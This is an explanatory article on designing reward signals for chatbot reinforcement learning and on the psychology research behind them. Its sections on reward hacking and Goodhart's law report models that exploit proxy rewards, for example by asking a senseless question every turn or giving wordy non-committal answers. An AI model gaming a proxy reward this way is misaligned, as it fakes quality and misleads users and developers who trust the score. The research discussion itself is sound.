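# Rewarding language models for good conversation: how the rewards are built and whether they capture what people value

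## Rewards, proxies and the chain from a finding to a trained model

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text, then training it further on scores for its replies. Replies are easy to score when the chatbot is solving equations, but somebody has to decide what earns a high score for good conversation. Some researchers have based that decision on the psychology of conversation, which treats asking questions, for example, as part of attentive listening. But *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that was rewarded partly for asking questions and ended up asking a senseless question at every turn.

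That outcome is consistent with the psychology. A question can show attention when a curious person asks it, but not when a model asks it because training made questions the easiest way to get a high score.

### Conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making the better-scoring actions more likely. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, apply its standard vocabulary to dialogue. The *state* is the situation the system faces, which in casual chat is the conversation so far and, in their account, the user's intent. The *action* is the reply. The *reward* is a number that follows the action; for casual chat they list user engagement, measured by how many turns a session lasts. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state, and in a language model it assigns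 a probability to each possible reply. No teacher supplies the correct reply, unlike in supervised learning, where the model learns to reproduce examples.

Suppose a user writes that she has finished her thesis. The model might give a probability of 30 per cent to a plain congratulation, 10 per cent to "What was it about?", and spread the rest over thousands of other replies. It draws one reply at random according to those probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a reply that contains a question and 0 for any other, then each time the model draws "What was it about?", the training step makes that reply slightly more likely, at the expense of the others. After enough steps, most of the model's replies contain a question, although the training never takes into account why a user might welcome one.

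The simplest algorithm of this sort is REINFORCE, which Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, applied to chatbots. Its update is

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx R_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $J$ for the total reward the model can expect. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and $R_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $R_t$ is negative. $R_t$ adds up the rewards that come after the action, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so in principle a reply can earn credit for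 something the user does three turns later. In Q-learning, the family of methods that Jaques and colleagues used, the model instead learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the policy favours actions with high estimates.

Researchers differ on what should count as one action. Gao and colleagues treat the whole reply as one action. Jaques and colleagues treat each word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word) as an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. An Atari game, a common test for reinforcement learning, has only tens of actions. Working word by word also makes distant rewards hard to use. Jaques and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so, going by their equations, a reward that arrives ten words later keeps about a thousandth of its weight. Saleh and colleagues similarly argued that it is hard to assign credit for the course of a conversation to particular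 words, and they added a decision at the level of the whole utterance.

Training also needs conversations, and live ones with real users are slow to collect and risky while the model is still learning. Jaques and colleagues recorded people chatting with more than 40 earlier models and then trained on the fixed recordings, which is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues had the model talk to a frozen copy of itself. Both groups started from a *base model* that had already learned from ordinary conversations. To keep the trained model close to the base model, Jaques and colleagues added a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from the base model's. The model that asked senseless questions was trained without this penalty.

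### Why there is no answer key

Anyone can compare the solution of an equation with the right answer or run code against tests. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe reliable checks like these as the foundation for recent progress in mathematical reasoning and competitive programming. Open-ended tasks lack such checks because there are several ways to fulfil a request and many more to fulfil it partly. They study the building of small web applications, where one can at least check whether the program runs, while small talk has no equivalent check.

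Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) give an example of this problem in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*. One speaker tells the other that the airline is offering them discount tickets on a honeymoon package in... and trails off. Five language models each supplied the next line, guessing the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. Some answered in a word or two, and one added effusive thanks. All five replies fit, but an answer key that listed only one would mark the other four wrong. Replies that fit can still differ in quality. For every pair of replies, Lee and colleagues also asked people which they would prefer from a conversation partner. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the general situation as "many acceptable responses, yet no perfect response".

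*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether the benefits of training on checkable problems carry over to open-ended requests. When the reward came from a program that verifies answers, quality on open-ended requests stayed low whatever prompts were used in training. When it came from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a score for a reply, quality rose as the training prompts became more open-ended. With the reward model, the score on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, was 34.3 after training on mathematics prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to pick the better of two answers, so its scores are themselves a proxy for human judgment.

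Such a stand-in is called a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that training uses in place of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, writes $r^*$ for what the developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and calls the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks replies differently from $r^*$. A proxy can therefore get the size of the differences between replies wrong without being misspecified, as long as the better reply always scores higher. Nobody can compute $r^*$ for conversation, so nobody can check the ranking directly. The closest alternative is to ask people, but the survey counts human annotations as proxies too.

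### Four links from people to a chatbot

To apply psychology to a chatbot, researchers start with a finding about people, choose a way to measure it, train a model to score well on that measure, and have a person judge the result. Any one of these steps can fail while the others succeed, and the failures need different fixes.

For question-asking, Jaques and colleagues rely on a finding by the communication researcher Graham Bodie and others that asking questions is associated with being an attentive and responsive listener. Such a finding might be wrong. Even if the correlation is real, perhaps people ask questions because they are already paying attention, in which case making a chatbot ask more questions would not make it more attentive. A finding about two people also may not apply to a person and a program, since we presumably like a friend's question partly because the friend wants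 to know the answer.

The measure has to stand for the quality that the finding was about, which psychologists call the *construct*. Attentiveness can't be counted directly, so a programmer counts something related to it, such as question words and question marks. That measure would wrongly credit "Why would anyone care?", which contains both but is dismissive, and would miss "Tell me more about the thesis", which shows interest but has no question mark.

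Training can spoil a measure that worked tolerably well on ordinary conversation. Saleh and colleagues used the same question reward with two training methods. Word-by-word REINFORCE quickly produced a model that repeated a single question, and users rated the quality of its conversation at 2.39 on a seven-point scale, the lowest of the ten models compared. The method with the additional utterance-level decision produced the highest-rated model, at 3.27. The paper gives no margins of error for these ratings. A bad chatbot is therefore not enough to show that the finding or the measure was wrong. Training can also fail to raise the measure. In the 2019 study, the model rewarded for the number of words it drew from users did not draw the most.

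The last link is the verdict, usually a *quality rating* that someone gives after chatting with the model or reading a conversation. The raters in the 2020 study by Jaques and colleagues were 80 paid online workers who chatted with each model for at least six turns. That is long enough to notice that a chatbot repeats itself, but much too short to learn whether anyone would want to talk to it again a month later. A rating given on the spot may differ from a *considered judgement*, which is what a person says after reflection or later experience.

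Still, a team cannot notice that the rest of the chain has failed without some judgment from outside the reward. In the 2020 study, users reacted more warmly to the main trained models than to the base model but rated them lower. A team that watched only the reactions would have reported a success. Similarly, in the results of Saleh and colleagues, the lowest-rated question model also held the longest chats of the ten. It would have ranked first on turns per session, the engagement reward that Gao and colleagues list for casual chat.

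### Whose words the reward counts

In their 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate rewards and grouped them by whose words they measure. A *bot-side reward* depends on the model's own words, for example whether it asked a question. A *user-side reward* depends on the person's response, for example whether she types "haha". An *interaction reward* depends on how the two speakers' messages relate, for example how many words the reply shares with the user's message.

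This grouping matters mainly because the model has more control over some rewards than others. A model can raise a bot-side reward on its own, and the 2019 paper concedes that this makes its question reward easy to exploit. User-side rewards are harder to raise because the user has to do something. They are probably harder to fake too, although a chatbot could get plenty of laughter by talking nonsense. Interaction rewards can also be exploited, even though they involve the user's words, because the model writes second. It could get a nearly perfect similarity score by repeating the user's sentence.

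User-side rewards also require responses from a real user, either live or recorded. A model that trains against a copy of itself gets only the copy's imitation of a person's responses, and none of the five rewards in the study by Saleh and colleagues is based on a real person's reaction.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a vote or a star rating. *Implicit feedback* is a signal developers infer from the user's behaviour without asking her to judge anything, such as the mood or length of her next message. In systems for tasks like booking tables, the signal can also be that she interrupts or starts over. A bot-side reward uses no feedback from users, explicit or implicit.

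Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than implicit feedback but harder to get. Jaques and colleagues built a chat page with an up arrow and a down arrow beside every reply. They told users to vote, but users mostly didn't, so the votes were too sparse to train on well. They preferred implicit feedback because every message the user types provides it, but it is ambiguous. A long message may mean that the user is absorbed, or that she is explaining again what she meant.

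In the 2020 study, the researchers also used votes to test the candidate rewards, checking which were higher on replies that users had voted up than on replies they had voted down. Conversation length, a popular sign of engagement, was not higher on the upvoted replies. A few deliberate judgements can therefore test a measure based on signals users never meant to give, even when there are far too few judgements to serve as the reward.

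### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses a stricter formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which optimising the proxy must lower the expected true reward. A model whose score rises while its conversation does not improve would not meet that definition. The looser sense is more useful for chatbots, because their true reward can't be measured directly and it can be hard to tell a small harm from no change.

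Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, asking questions can be a decent sign of attentiveness in people who aren't doing it to earn a reward, but it can be a poor sign in a model that training has pushed to ask them.

A model needs no cunning to hack its reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), reviewing earlier work, attributes the gap between score and quality to the proxy, not to any intent of the system that optimises it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an example from outside conversation, in which a legal model trained on surface features of good legal writing. Its answers became wordier and permanently non-committal, with more citations and jargon, but their true quality did not rise. The paper also proves that, for a reward of this type with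 no penalty for declining to commit, the non-committal policy is optimal. A better training algorithm would not have helped, because evasive answers earned the highest reward.

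## What research on human conversation has found

In their 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues support rewards for emotion, laughter, paraphrase, style matching and questions with one sentence of citations to psychology. The evidence behind those ideas is uneven. Some comes from experiments and some from correlations in a few dozen speed dates, and one cited paper classifies the humour friends use without testing its effects. Whether a machine would get the same results as the people studied depends on why each behaviour works, which is often the least certain part of the research.

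### Grice's maxims

Jaques and colleagues also cite the theory of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice held that people in conversation normally try to make contributions that suit the purpose of the exchange, and assume that others do too. He described four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (*quantity*), say nothing they believe to be false or have no evidence for (*quality*), be relevant (*relation*), and be clear, brief and orderly (*manner*).

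Grice proposed these maxims mainly to explain how people convey more than they say, although they look like a marking scheme for replies. Suppose a friend asks whether a concert was good, and you answer that the seats were comfortable. She gathers that the music was poor, but only because she assumes that your answer is relevant and that you would have praised the music if you could.

Grice designed his conversational maxims for the efficient exchange of information, and he acknowledged that talk has other purposes and follows other rules, such as politeness. The maxims can therefore explain why a reply is confusing or irrelevant, but they explain little about why one stranger comes to like another.

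### Questions and liking

The best evidence that questions affect a conversation comes from *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017). To learn how many questions people naturally ask, the researchers ran a pilot study, described in an earlier manuscript of the paper, in which 67 pairs of strangers got to know each other by instant message for fifteen minutes. Participants asked an average of 6.72 questions each. The researchers took four questions (the 25th percentile) as a low number and nine (the 75th) as a high one.

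In the first experiment, 199 pairs of strangers chatted in the same way from separate cubicles. The researchers told one member of each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four, and to keep the instruction secret. Afterwards the other member answered four items about how much they liked their partner. Partners told to ask many questions received an average liking score of 5.79, compared with 5.31 for those told to ask few. The difference is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.35). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person who was asked many questions would report more liking than a randomly chosen person who was asked few about 60 per cent of the time.

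Participants were randomly assigned how many questions to ask, so the instruction caused the difference. In a second experiment, with 169 pairs of online workers, both partners received instructions, and the effect was somewhat smaller, 6.02 against 5.79 (*d* = 0.27). The number of questions people were told to ask had no detectable effect on how much they liked their partners. People who asked many questions didn't expect their partners to like them more for it in either experiment.

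The first experiment also tested what the askers had learned. Each participant guessed how much their partner enjoyed activities such as cooking and sports, and the researchers compared the guesses with the partner's own answers. People told to ask many questions did not guess reliably better than people told to ask few. Among participants given no instructions, however, those who asked at a higher rate tended to guess better (a correlation of 0.25). Huang and colleagues suggest that having to come up with extra questions may have interfered with remembering the answers. If so, people can become more likeable by asking questions without taking in much more of what they hear, which would make question-asking an unreliable measure of attentiveness.

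Huang and colleagues also showed transcripts from the online experiment to 612 outsiders who, unlike the conversation partners, liked the heavy questioners no more than the light ones. These readers slightly preferred people who had received many questions, perhaps because those people had revealed more about themselves. Participants and transcript readers can therefore favour different speakers, which matters for any chatbot study that has to choose between their ratings.

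In both experiments, strangers who never saw or heard each other conversed by text, much as people do with a chatbot. The effect evidently doesn't need eye contact or a warm voice. But participants presumably believed that a person was asking the questions, and the researchers dropped pairs in which someone reported not having been matched with another participant.

A model that asks a question at every turn is also well outside the range the experiments covered. People told to ask many questions asked one in 39 per cent of their turns in the laboratory and 46 per cent online. Huang and colleagues suspect that liking falls again if someone keeps asking and discloses nothing in return, and they leave open what would happen if a person asked fifty questions.

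### Follow-up questions, and why they might work

Huang and colleagues counted questions by counting question marks, a method that agreed almost perfectly with human coders. To find out which questions mattered, they had research assistants read the conversations from both experiments and sort the questions into six types. About 41 per cent were *follow-up questions*, which ask the partner to say more about something they have already mentioned. If someone says she is planning a trip to Canada, asking whether she has been there before is a follow-up. Another 28 per cent were *full-switch questions*, which move to an unrelated topic, and 19 per cent were *mirror questions*, which return a question the partner has just asked ("How about you?"). The rest were greetings, partial changes of topic and rhetorical questions.

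Only follow-up questions predicted liking. People who asked more of them also seemed more *responsive*, a term psychologists use for showing understanding, validation and care. People who asked more full-switch questions seemed less responsive. Counting question marks in human conversation is therefore a good way to detect questions but a poor way to tell which kind they are.

The evidence on follow-up questions is weaker than the main result, because the researchers assigned how many questions participants asked but let them choose the type. People who choose to ask follow-ups may differ in other ways from people who change the subject. Still, the instruction to ask more questions raised the share that were follow-ups, from 28 per cent among people told to ask few to 41.5 per cent among people told to ask many. Huang and colleagues suppose that people who ask more hear more, and so have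 more to follow up on.

The researchers have offered two explanations of why questions increase liking. In the earlier manuscript, they proposed that people enjoy talking about themselves and credit the questioner for the pleasure. They cited Tamir and Mitchell (2012), whose participants gave up money to answer questions about themselves, and gave up more when another person would see the answers. In the published paper, the explanation is responsiveness instead of self-disclosure. Coders who did not know which instructions participants had received rated the heavy questioners as more responsive in both experiments, and in a statistical analysis that difference accounted for part of the effect on liking. In the online experiment, however, the responsiveness ratings were only 4.69 against 4.62, and the confidence interval for how much of the effect they explained extended down to zero.

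Which of these explanations is right matters a lot for a chatbot. If people mainly enjoy talking about themselves, a program that gets them talking might do nearly as well as a person, although Tamir and Mitchell's participants paid extra for a human audience. If people like the questioner because the question shows somebody cares, the effect should shrink once they believe nobody is there to care. Huang and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two explanations because every questioner was human.

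### A dispute over speed dates

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in recordings of 110 heterosexual speed daters who each went on 15 to 19 four-minute dates. They trained a program on the hand-sorted questions, and it identified follow-ups with 87 per cent accuracy. After each date, both people had said whether they wanted another. Once the analysis accounted for men's greater willingness to say yes, daters who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates. A difference of 8 per cent in follow-up rate was associated with about one more second date for every twenty first dates.

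The researchers didn't assign daters to ask questions, so this is a correlation. When they also controlled for how desirable each dater was overall, they no longer found a reliable link between follow-up questions and success. So daters who generally asked more follow-ups generally did better, but there was no clear sign that a given dater did better on the dates where they asked more than usual. This fits the researchers' view that asking questions is largely a stable trait, but it would also fit the possibility that attractive or socially skilled people happen to ask good questions.

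Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the recordings and reached quite different conclusions. Their method separates a person's general tendency to ask questions, a partner's tendency to draw them out, and effects specific to the pair. Only about a third of the variation in question-asking came from the asker's own tendency, and another third from the particular pair. Follow-up and switch questions largely rose and fell together. Asking an opposite-sex partner more questions tended to go with fewer offers of a second date, at least for men. Kluger and Malloy concluded that getting a second date differs from being liked, and that asking questions differs from listening.

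In *It helps to ask*, Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019) replied that the critics had tested the wrong variables, used methods that did not suit the data and ignored results from the two experiments. The statistical dispute is about the speed dates, so its outcome doesn't affect the random assignment in the experiments. But Kluger and Malloy's distinction between asking and listening doesn't depend on the speed dates either, and it is consistent with the laboratory result that asking more questions did not reliably improve knowledge of the partner.

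The paper has also come under scrutiny because one of its authors, Francesca Gino, was accused of data fraud in other work, which she has denied. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data, the other four authors say she was not involved in collecting data for any of the paper's studies. An independent audit later found several minor reporting errors but confirmed the conclusions, according to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* (2025).

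### Paraphrase and the appearance of listening

*Active listening* is a set of techniques that includes paraphrasing what the other person said and asking about it. Trainers in many professions teach it, usually with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Active Listening In Peer Interviews* (Weger, Castle and Emmett, 2010) tested paraphrasing by itself. Interviewers asked 180 undergraduates for their opinions on comprehensive examinations, then responded with either a paraphrase or a simple acknowledgement. Students whose views were paraphrased found the listener more socially attractive, but they were no more satisfied with the conversation and felt no better understood.

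In one sentence, Jaques and colleagues cite this experiment for two claims, that emotion is important in creating a sense of understanding and that paraphrase helps make good conversation. The result does not fit the first claim well, because the experiment varied paraphrase, and feeling understood was one of the outcomes that did not improve. It supports the second claim only if "good conversation" means liking the listener.

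*Supportive Communication and the Adequate Paraphrase* draws on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that an adequate paraphrase restates both the content of a message and the feelings that go with it. The paper points out that the benefits are well documented in formal helping, such as counselling, but that people have assumed they extend to everyday support with little testing. A client has come for help and expects a certain kind of attention, whereas a friend may find it odd to hear her own sentence repeated back to her. In everyday supportive talk, people rate helpers who acknowledge their feelings and show warmth in their body language as better listeners, but the effects are small and vary with how researchers define active listening.

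*Listening Competence in Initial Interactions I* (2012), the Bodie study behind the question reward, distinguishes "what listening is" from "what listeners do" in its subtitle. A speaker has to infer a listener's attention from outward behaviour such as nods, questions and well-timed murmurs. A link between asking questions and seeming attentive therefore shows which signs people rely on, and it can hold even when those signs mislead them.

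UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* describes five experiments on live conversation, some of it over Zoom, by Hanne Collins, Alison Wood Brooks and colleagues. Some listeners had instructions or incentives to pay attention, while others were meant to let their attention slip or divide it. Speakers struggled to tell the difference and often believed they had a listener's attention when they didn't. The researchers concluded that people can and do successfully feign attentiveness.

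People who aren't listening can still make a speaker feel heard by showing signs of attention, which gives some reason to expect that a machine could too. It also means that feeling heard is poor evidence that anyone listened. If people misjudge this face to face, a user reading a chatbot's text is unlikely to do better.

### Laughter and shared style

*Laughter* (1996) describes about 1,200 episodes of laughter that Robert Provine and his assistants overheard in public places. Most followed ordinary remarks, and fewer than a fifth followed anything resembling a joke. Speakers also laughed considerably more than listeners. These findings show that a laugh seldom means the last remark was funny, but because the study was observational, it can't show how laughter affects a conversation.

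Jaques and colleagues cite Jennifer Hay's *Functions of Humor in the Conversations of Men and Women* (2000) on laughter and solidarity. Hay studied recordings of groups of friends in New Zealand and classified their humour by purpose. Some of it built solidarity, as when someone told a funny story at her own expense, some asserted power over others, and some helped the speaker cope with a difficulty. Hay didn't measure whether groups that laughed more became closer, and the people she studied were already friends. A program that counts laughs would give the same credit to a shared joke as to a cruel one that the victim laughs off.

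Neither study gives much reason to expect that a chatbot would create a bond with users by making them laugh. Friends who laugh together usually share a history and know that they both find the same thing funny. Laughing in person is also partly involuntary, whereas people choose to type "haha", often just to be polite.

In *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (2011), Molly Ireland, Richard Slatcher and colleagues measured style matching by comparing how often two people used *function words* such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. These words reveal little about the topic, so two people can match closely while discussing different things. In transcripts of 40 speed dates, both people wanted further contact in 33.3 per cent of the pairs with above-median matching, against 9.1 per cent of the other pairs. Those percentages come to six pairs and two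 pairs, so a handful of different decisions could have removed the difference.

The same paper followed 86 dating couples who had shared their instant messages. Three months later, 76.7 per cent of the couples with above-median matching were still together, against 53.5 per cent of the rest. The sample was larger and the outcome more serious, but the researchers again only observed. Partners who pay close attention to each other may drift into the same style without noticing. If so, a program that copies the user's pronouns and articles would reproduce the matching without the attention that causes it. Staying together for three months also has no clear equivalent in a single chat with a program.

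### Timing, and when conversations end

People also judge a conversation by how quickly people reply. In *Fast Response Times Signal Social Connection in Conversation* (2022), Emma Templeton and colleagues recorded pairs of strangers and pairs of friends talking and asked them how connected they had felt. People felt more connected when the gaps between turns were shorter, and this feeling was linked mainly to how fast their partner responded. The researchers also altered the gaps in recordings, and outside listeners judged the same conversation to be more connected when the replies came faster. This shows that speed affects what listeners infer, but not that replying faster would bring two people closer.

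In a later paper, *Long Gaps Between Turns Are Awkward for Strangers but Not for Friends* (2023), Templeton and colleagues looked at the longest silences. Between strangers, these tended to mark moments of disconnection. Friends had more of them, and theirs tended to come when they felt closer. A fixed penalty for silence would therefore be wrong for some pairs.

People can reply quickly because they predict when a speaker will finish. Umair and de Ruiter (2026), in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, describe earlier experiments in which people could still anticipate the end of a turn when the speaker's pitch was flattened. They did worse when they could hear the intonation but not make out the words. Listeners also notice many openings that they don't use. Umair and de Ruiter used recordings of single speakers and the responses of 118 listeners,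 who said something like "hmm" or "yes" whenever they felt there was an opportunity to speak. By the researchers' criterion, 842 of 5,195 positions between or after words were openings, or about one in six. In ordinary conversation listeners let most such openings pass, so researchers who count only actual responses will miss a large part of good timing, which includes knowing when to keep quiet.

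There is little reason to expect these timing effects to carry over to a typed chatbot. Templeton and colleagues argue that fast replies are an honest signal because people can't deliberately control differences of less than a quarter of a second. A program's delay depends on its hardware and any pause its developers add. People might still react warmly to a quick voice assistant out of habit, but its speed would not indicate how well it had followed them.

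Conversation length is another possible measure, but it often doesn't match how long people want to talk. Jaques and colleagues (2019) treat longer conversations as a sign of engagement, which seems sensible because people can leave a conversation they dislike. Adam Mastroianni and colleagues (2021) tested a similar assumption in *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?* They asked people about their most recent conversation, mostly with someone they knew well, and had pairs of strangers talk in a laboratory for as long as they liked, up to a limit. Conversations almost never ended when both people wanted them to, and rarely ended when even one of them did. On average, the length people wanted differed from the length they got by about half the length of the conversation.

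Some participants in the study wanted to stop sooner and others wanted to go on. Two people often want to talk for different lengths of time, and each tends to hide the wish to leave, so neither can tell what the other wants. The length of a conversation between people is therefore a weak guide to how much either of them wanted to be in it. The study gives no estimate of what would happen if conversations ran longer or shorter.

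The length of a chatbot conversation may follow the user's wishes more closely than research on human conversation suggests, because a user can close a chat window without hurting anyone's feelings. But a long chat could also mean that the chatbot has failed to solve the user's problem.

### Behaviour that accompanies good conversation and behaviour that produces it

People who are enjoying a conversation laugh more, answer faster and probably match each other's style more closely. Some of these behaviors may improve the conversation, but much of this could be a result of enjoying it. The evidence from speed dates, couples and recorded conversations between friends is correlational, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

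Random assignment can show whether a behaviour causes liking. Huang and colleagues used it to test the number of questions a person asks, and Weger and colleagues used it to test paraphrasing. Both found that the behaviour makes people like the person who shows it. Among the participants in Huang and colleagues' first experiment who had no instructions, the correlation between how often they asked questions and how much their partners liked them was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. A researcher who had only this correlation might have concluded that questions hardly matter.

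Huang and colleagues told participants to ask at least nine questions, but left them to decide what to ask and when, and to notice when a question would be rude. Much of the benefit may have come from those decisions, especially since the extra questions tended to be follow-ups. Rewarding a model for question marks is like giving it the same instruction, but the model may not use the same judgement. To isolate the effect of asking questions, researchers would also have to control their content, for example by having some speakers ask follow-ups and others ask the same number of questions on unrelated topics.

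## How the findings were written as reward formulas

Some of the first reward formulas for open-ended chat came from engineers trying to fix faults in their own models. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started with a model trained on film and television subtitles to predict the next line. Such models often answer "I don't know", because that reply is common in the data and fits almost any context. Two copies talking to each other could also get stuck repeating "See you later".

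### Ease of answering, new information and coherence

Li and colleagues wanted lines that would keep a conversation going, so they rewarded *ease of answering*. They listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used the original model to estimate how likely each one was to follow the line being scored:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the line being scored, $S$ is the list of dull replies, $N_S$ is the number of replies in the list, $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the original model would answer $a$ with $s$. If the model gives every word of every dull reply a probability of one half, the reward is 0.69. If that probability falls to one tenth, the reward rises to 2.30.

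The idea draws partly on research into how people close conversations. Li and colleagues cite Schegloff and Sacks for the point that each turn constrains the next. But the formula measures what a model trained on subtitles would say next, not how easily a person could reply. A baffling insult might score well because "I have no idea" rarely follows one in films.

*Information flow* discourages a speaker from repeating itself. The model turns each line into a list of numbers, and the reward is the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the lists for the speaker's last two lines. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. A similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 2.30. Because the formula compares only consecutive lines by the same speaker, it does not penalize longer loops. Li and colleagues show a simulated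 conversation in which two speakers repeatedly ask each other's names and ages, but neither says the same thing twice in a row.

*Semantic coherence* is meant to stop the model from earning the other two rewards with gibberish. It adds the log-probability of the reply given the two previous lines to the log-probability of the previous line given the reply, each averaged per word. "I don't know" scores well on the first term because it could follow almost anything, but badly on the second because the previous line is hard to guess from it.

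Li and colleagues gave coherence a weight of 0.5 and the other two rewards 0.25 each. All three come from the model's own probabilities and representations, so no person's reaction affects the score. The researchers acknowledged that a hand-made reward can't cover everything that matters in an ideal conversation, and that the system would ideally get its rewards from people.

### Sentiment and laughter

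The group around Natasha Jaques at MIT tried to capture people's reactions more closely. Several of its members had already used measures such as sentiment to evaluate chatbots. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues computed a hybrid score from conversations that each chatbot held with itself. Across chatbots, the score correlated with every kind of human rating at above 0.7, whereas earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. This is encouraging, but training on a measure is a much harder test of it than ranking finished chatbots, because a chatbot in training can adapt to the measure.

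In the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues turned measures of this kind into rewards. For sentiment they used DeepMoji, a classifier trained on a huge number of tweets to predict which emojis a text contains. It assigns a probability to each of 64 common emojis. The researchers observed how it performed on online chat, weighted each emoji by how positive they judged it to be, and added up the weighted probabilities. In an invented example, if a smiling face has a weight of 1, a crying face −1 and a neutral face 0, a message with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these faces would score 0.3.

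The program applies this formula to the user's message for the *user sentiment* reward and to the model's reply for the *bot sentiment* reward. The 2019 set also had a reward for *sentiment transition*, meaning that the most positive moment of the conversation came after the most negative one.

The psychological claim was that emotion helps to create a sense of understanding, but the formula rewards cheerfulness. If a user writes that her father has died, "I'm so sorry, that must be awful" acknowledges her feelings, but a classifier of this kind would probably associate it with sad emojis and give it a low score. Her next message may well be sad too, however well the model has comforted her. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues also computed a *sentiment coherence* score, which measures how similar the two speakers' sentiments are, but they did not include it in the final set. Matching someone's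 sentiment is closer to acknowledging what they feel, though still quite different from it.

The laughter reward counts strings of letters in the user's message. The 2019 version counts "ha", and the 2020 version counts strings such as "ha" and "lol". "Hahaha" therefore scores three times as much as "ha", so the reward partly measures how long a laugh the user types. Unless the program checks for whole words, it would also count the "ha" in "what", "that" and "thanks".

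Hay's work was about the purpose of humour, which even a perfect detector of typed laughter would miss. A count of letters also can't distinguish a user who is laughing with the chatbot from one who is laughing at it. These models produced so much nonsense that the second case can't have been rare.

### Style matching becomes similarity of topic

The similarity reward departs furthest from the research that the papers cite for it. Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues measured style through function words. Jaques and colleagues cite that work but reward similarity of meaning. They explain that a chatbot would ideally adapt its style to each user, but most models of the time could barely stay on topic for a few utterances, so they rewarded staying on topic.

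To compute this, the program turns each message into a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers from a model that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The closer the reply's embedding is to the embedding of the user's message, the higher the reward. The 2020 study used the Universal Sentence Encoder to produce the embeddings, and added a separate *word similarity* reward for words the two messages share.

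This was a sensible fix for a model that wandered off topic, but the reward no longer tests the finding about couples and speed daters. Two people who matched closely in style but talked about different things would score low. The paraphrase finding, which the researchers also cite for this reward, fits better, since a paraphrase should be close to the original in meaning. Word overlap fits less well, because a good paraphrase uses different words. If a user writes "My dog died on Sunday", the reply "I'm so sorry" shares no words with the message, while "My dog likes Sunday" shares three of its four.

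### Repetition

The repetition rewards come from earlier chatbot research rather than from a psychological finding. That research found that people rate conversations higher when the model repeats itself less. Jaques and colleagues counted the words that occur more than once, ignoring very common ones such as "the", and made the count negative so that less repetition scores higher. They did this within each reply and again over the whole conversation. One of their trained models generated the line "i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people" in a chat with a user. The formula for a single reply penalises the second "excited" but ignores the repeated "i'm so" if "i'm" and "so" are both on the list of common words.

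Over a whole conversation, this rule can penalize the sustained interest that follow-up questions show. A model that keeps asking about a user's thesis has to repeat the word "thesis" or find a way around it, while a model that changes the subject every turn doesn't.

Saleh and colleagues penalised a model only for repeating words from its own previous turns, and they exempted common words and question words. A model could therefore begin every turn with "what" without penalty, but it would still be penalised for repeating the rest of the question.

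### Scoring a question

The formula for questions is the simplest. A reply earns 0.5 if it contains "how", "what", "where", "why", "when" or "who", and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark.

Suppose a user has written that she nursed her grandmother through a long illness, and consider three possible replies:

- "Where did you say to me?" contains a question word and a question mark, so it scores 1.0. One of the trained models in the 2019 study really produced this sentence.
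- "Was that hard for you?" has a question mark but none of the listed words, so it scores 0.5.
- "Tell me more about her" has neither, and scores 0.

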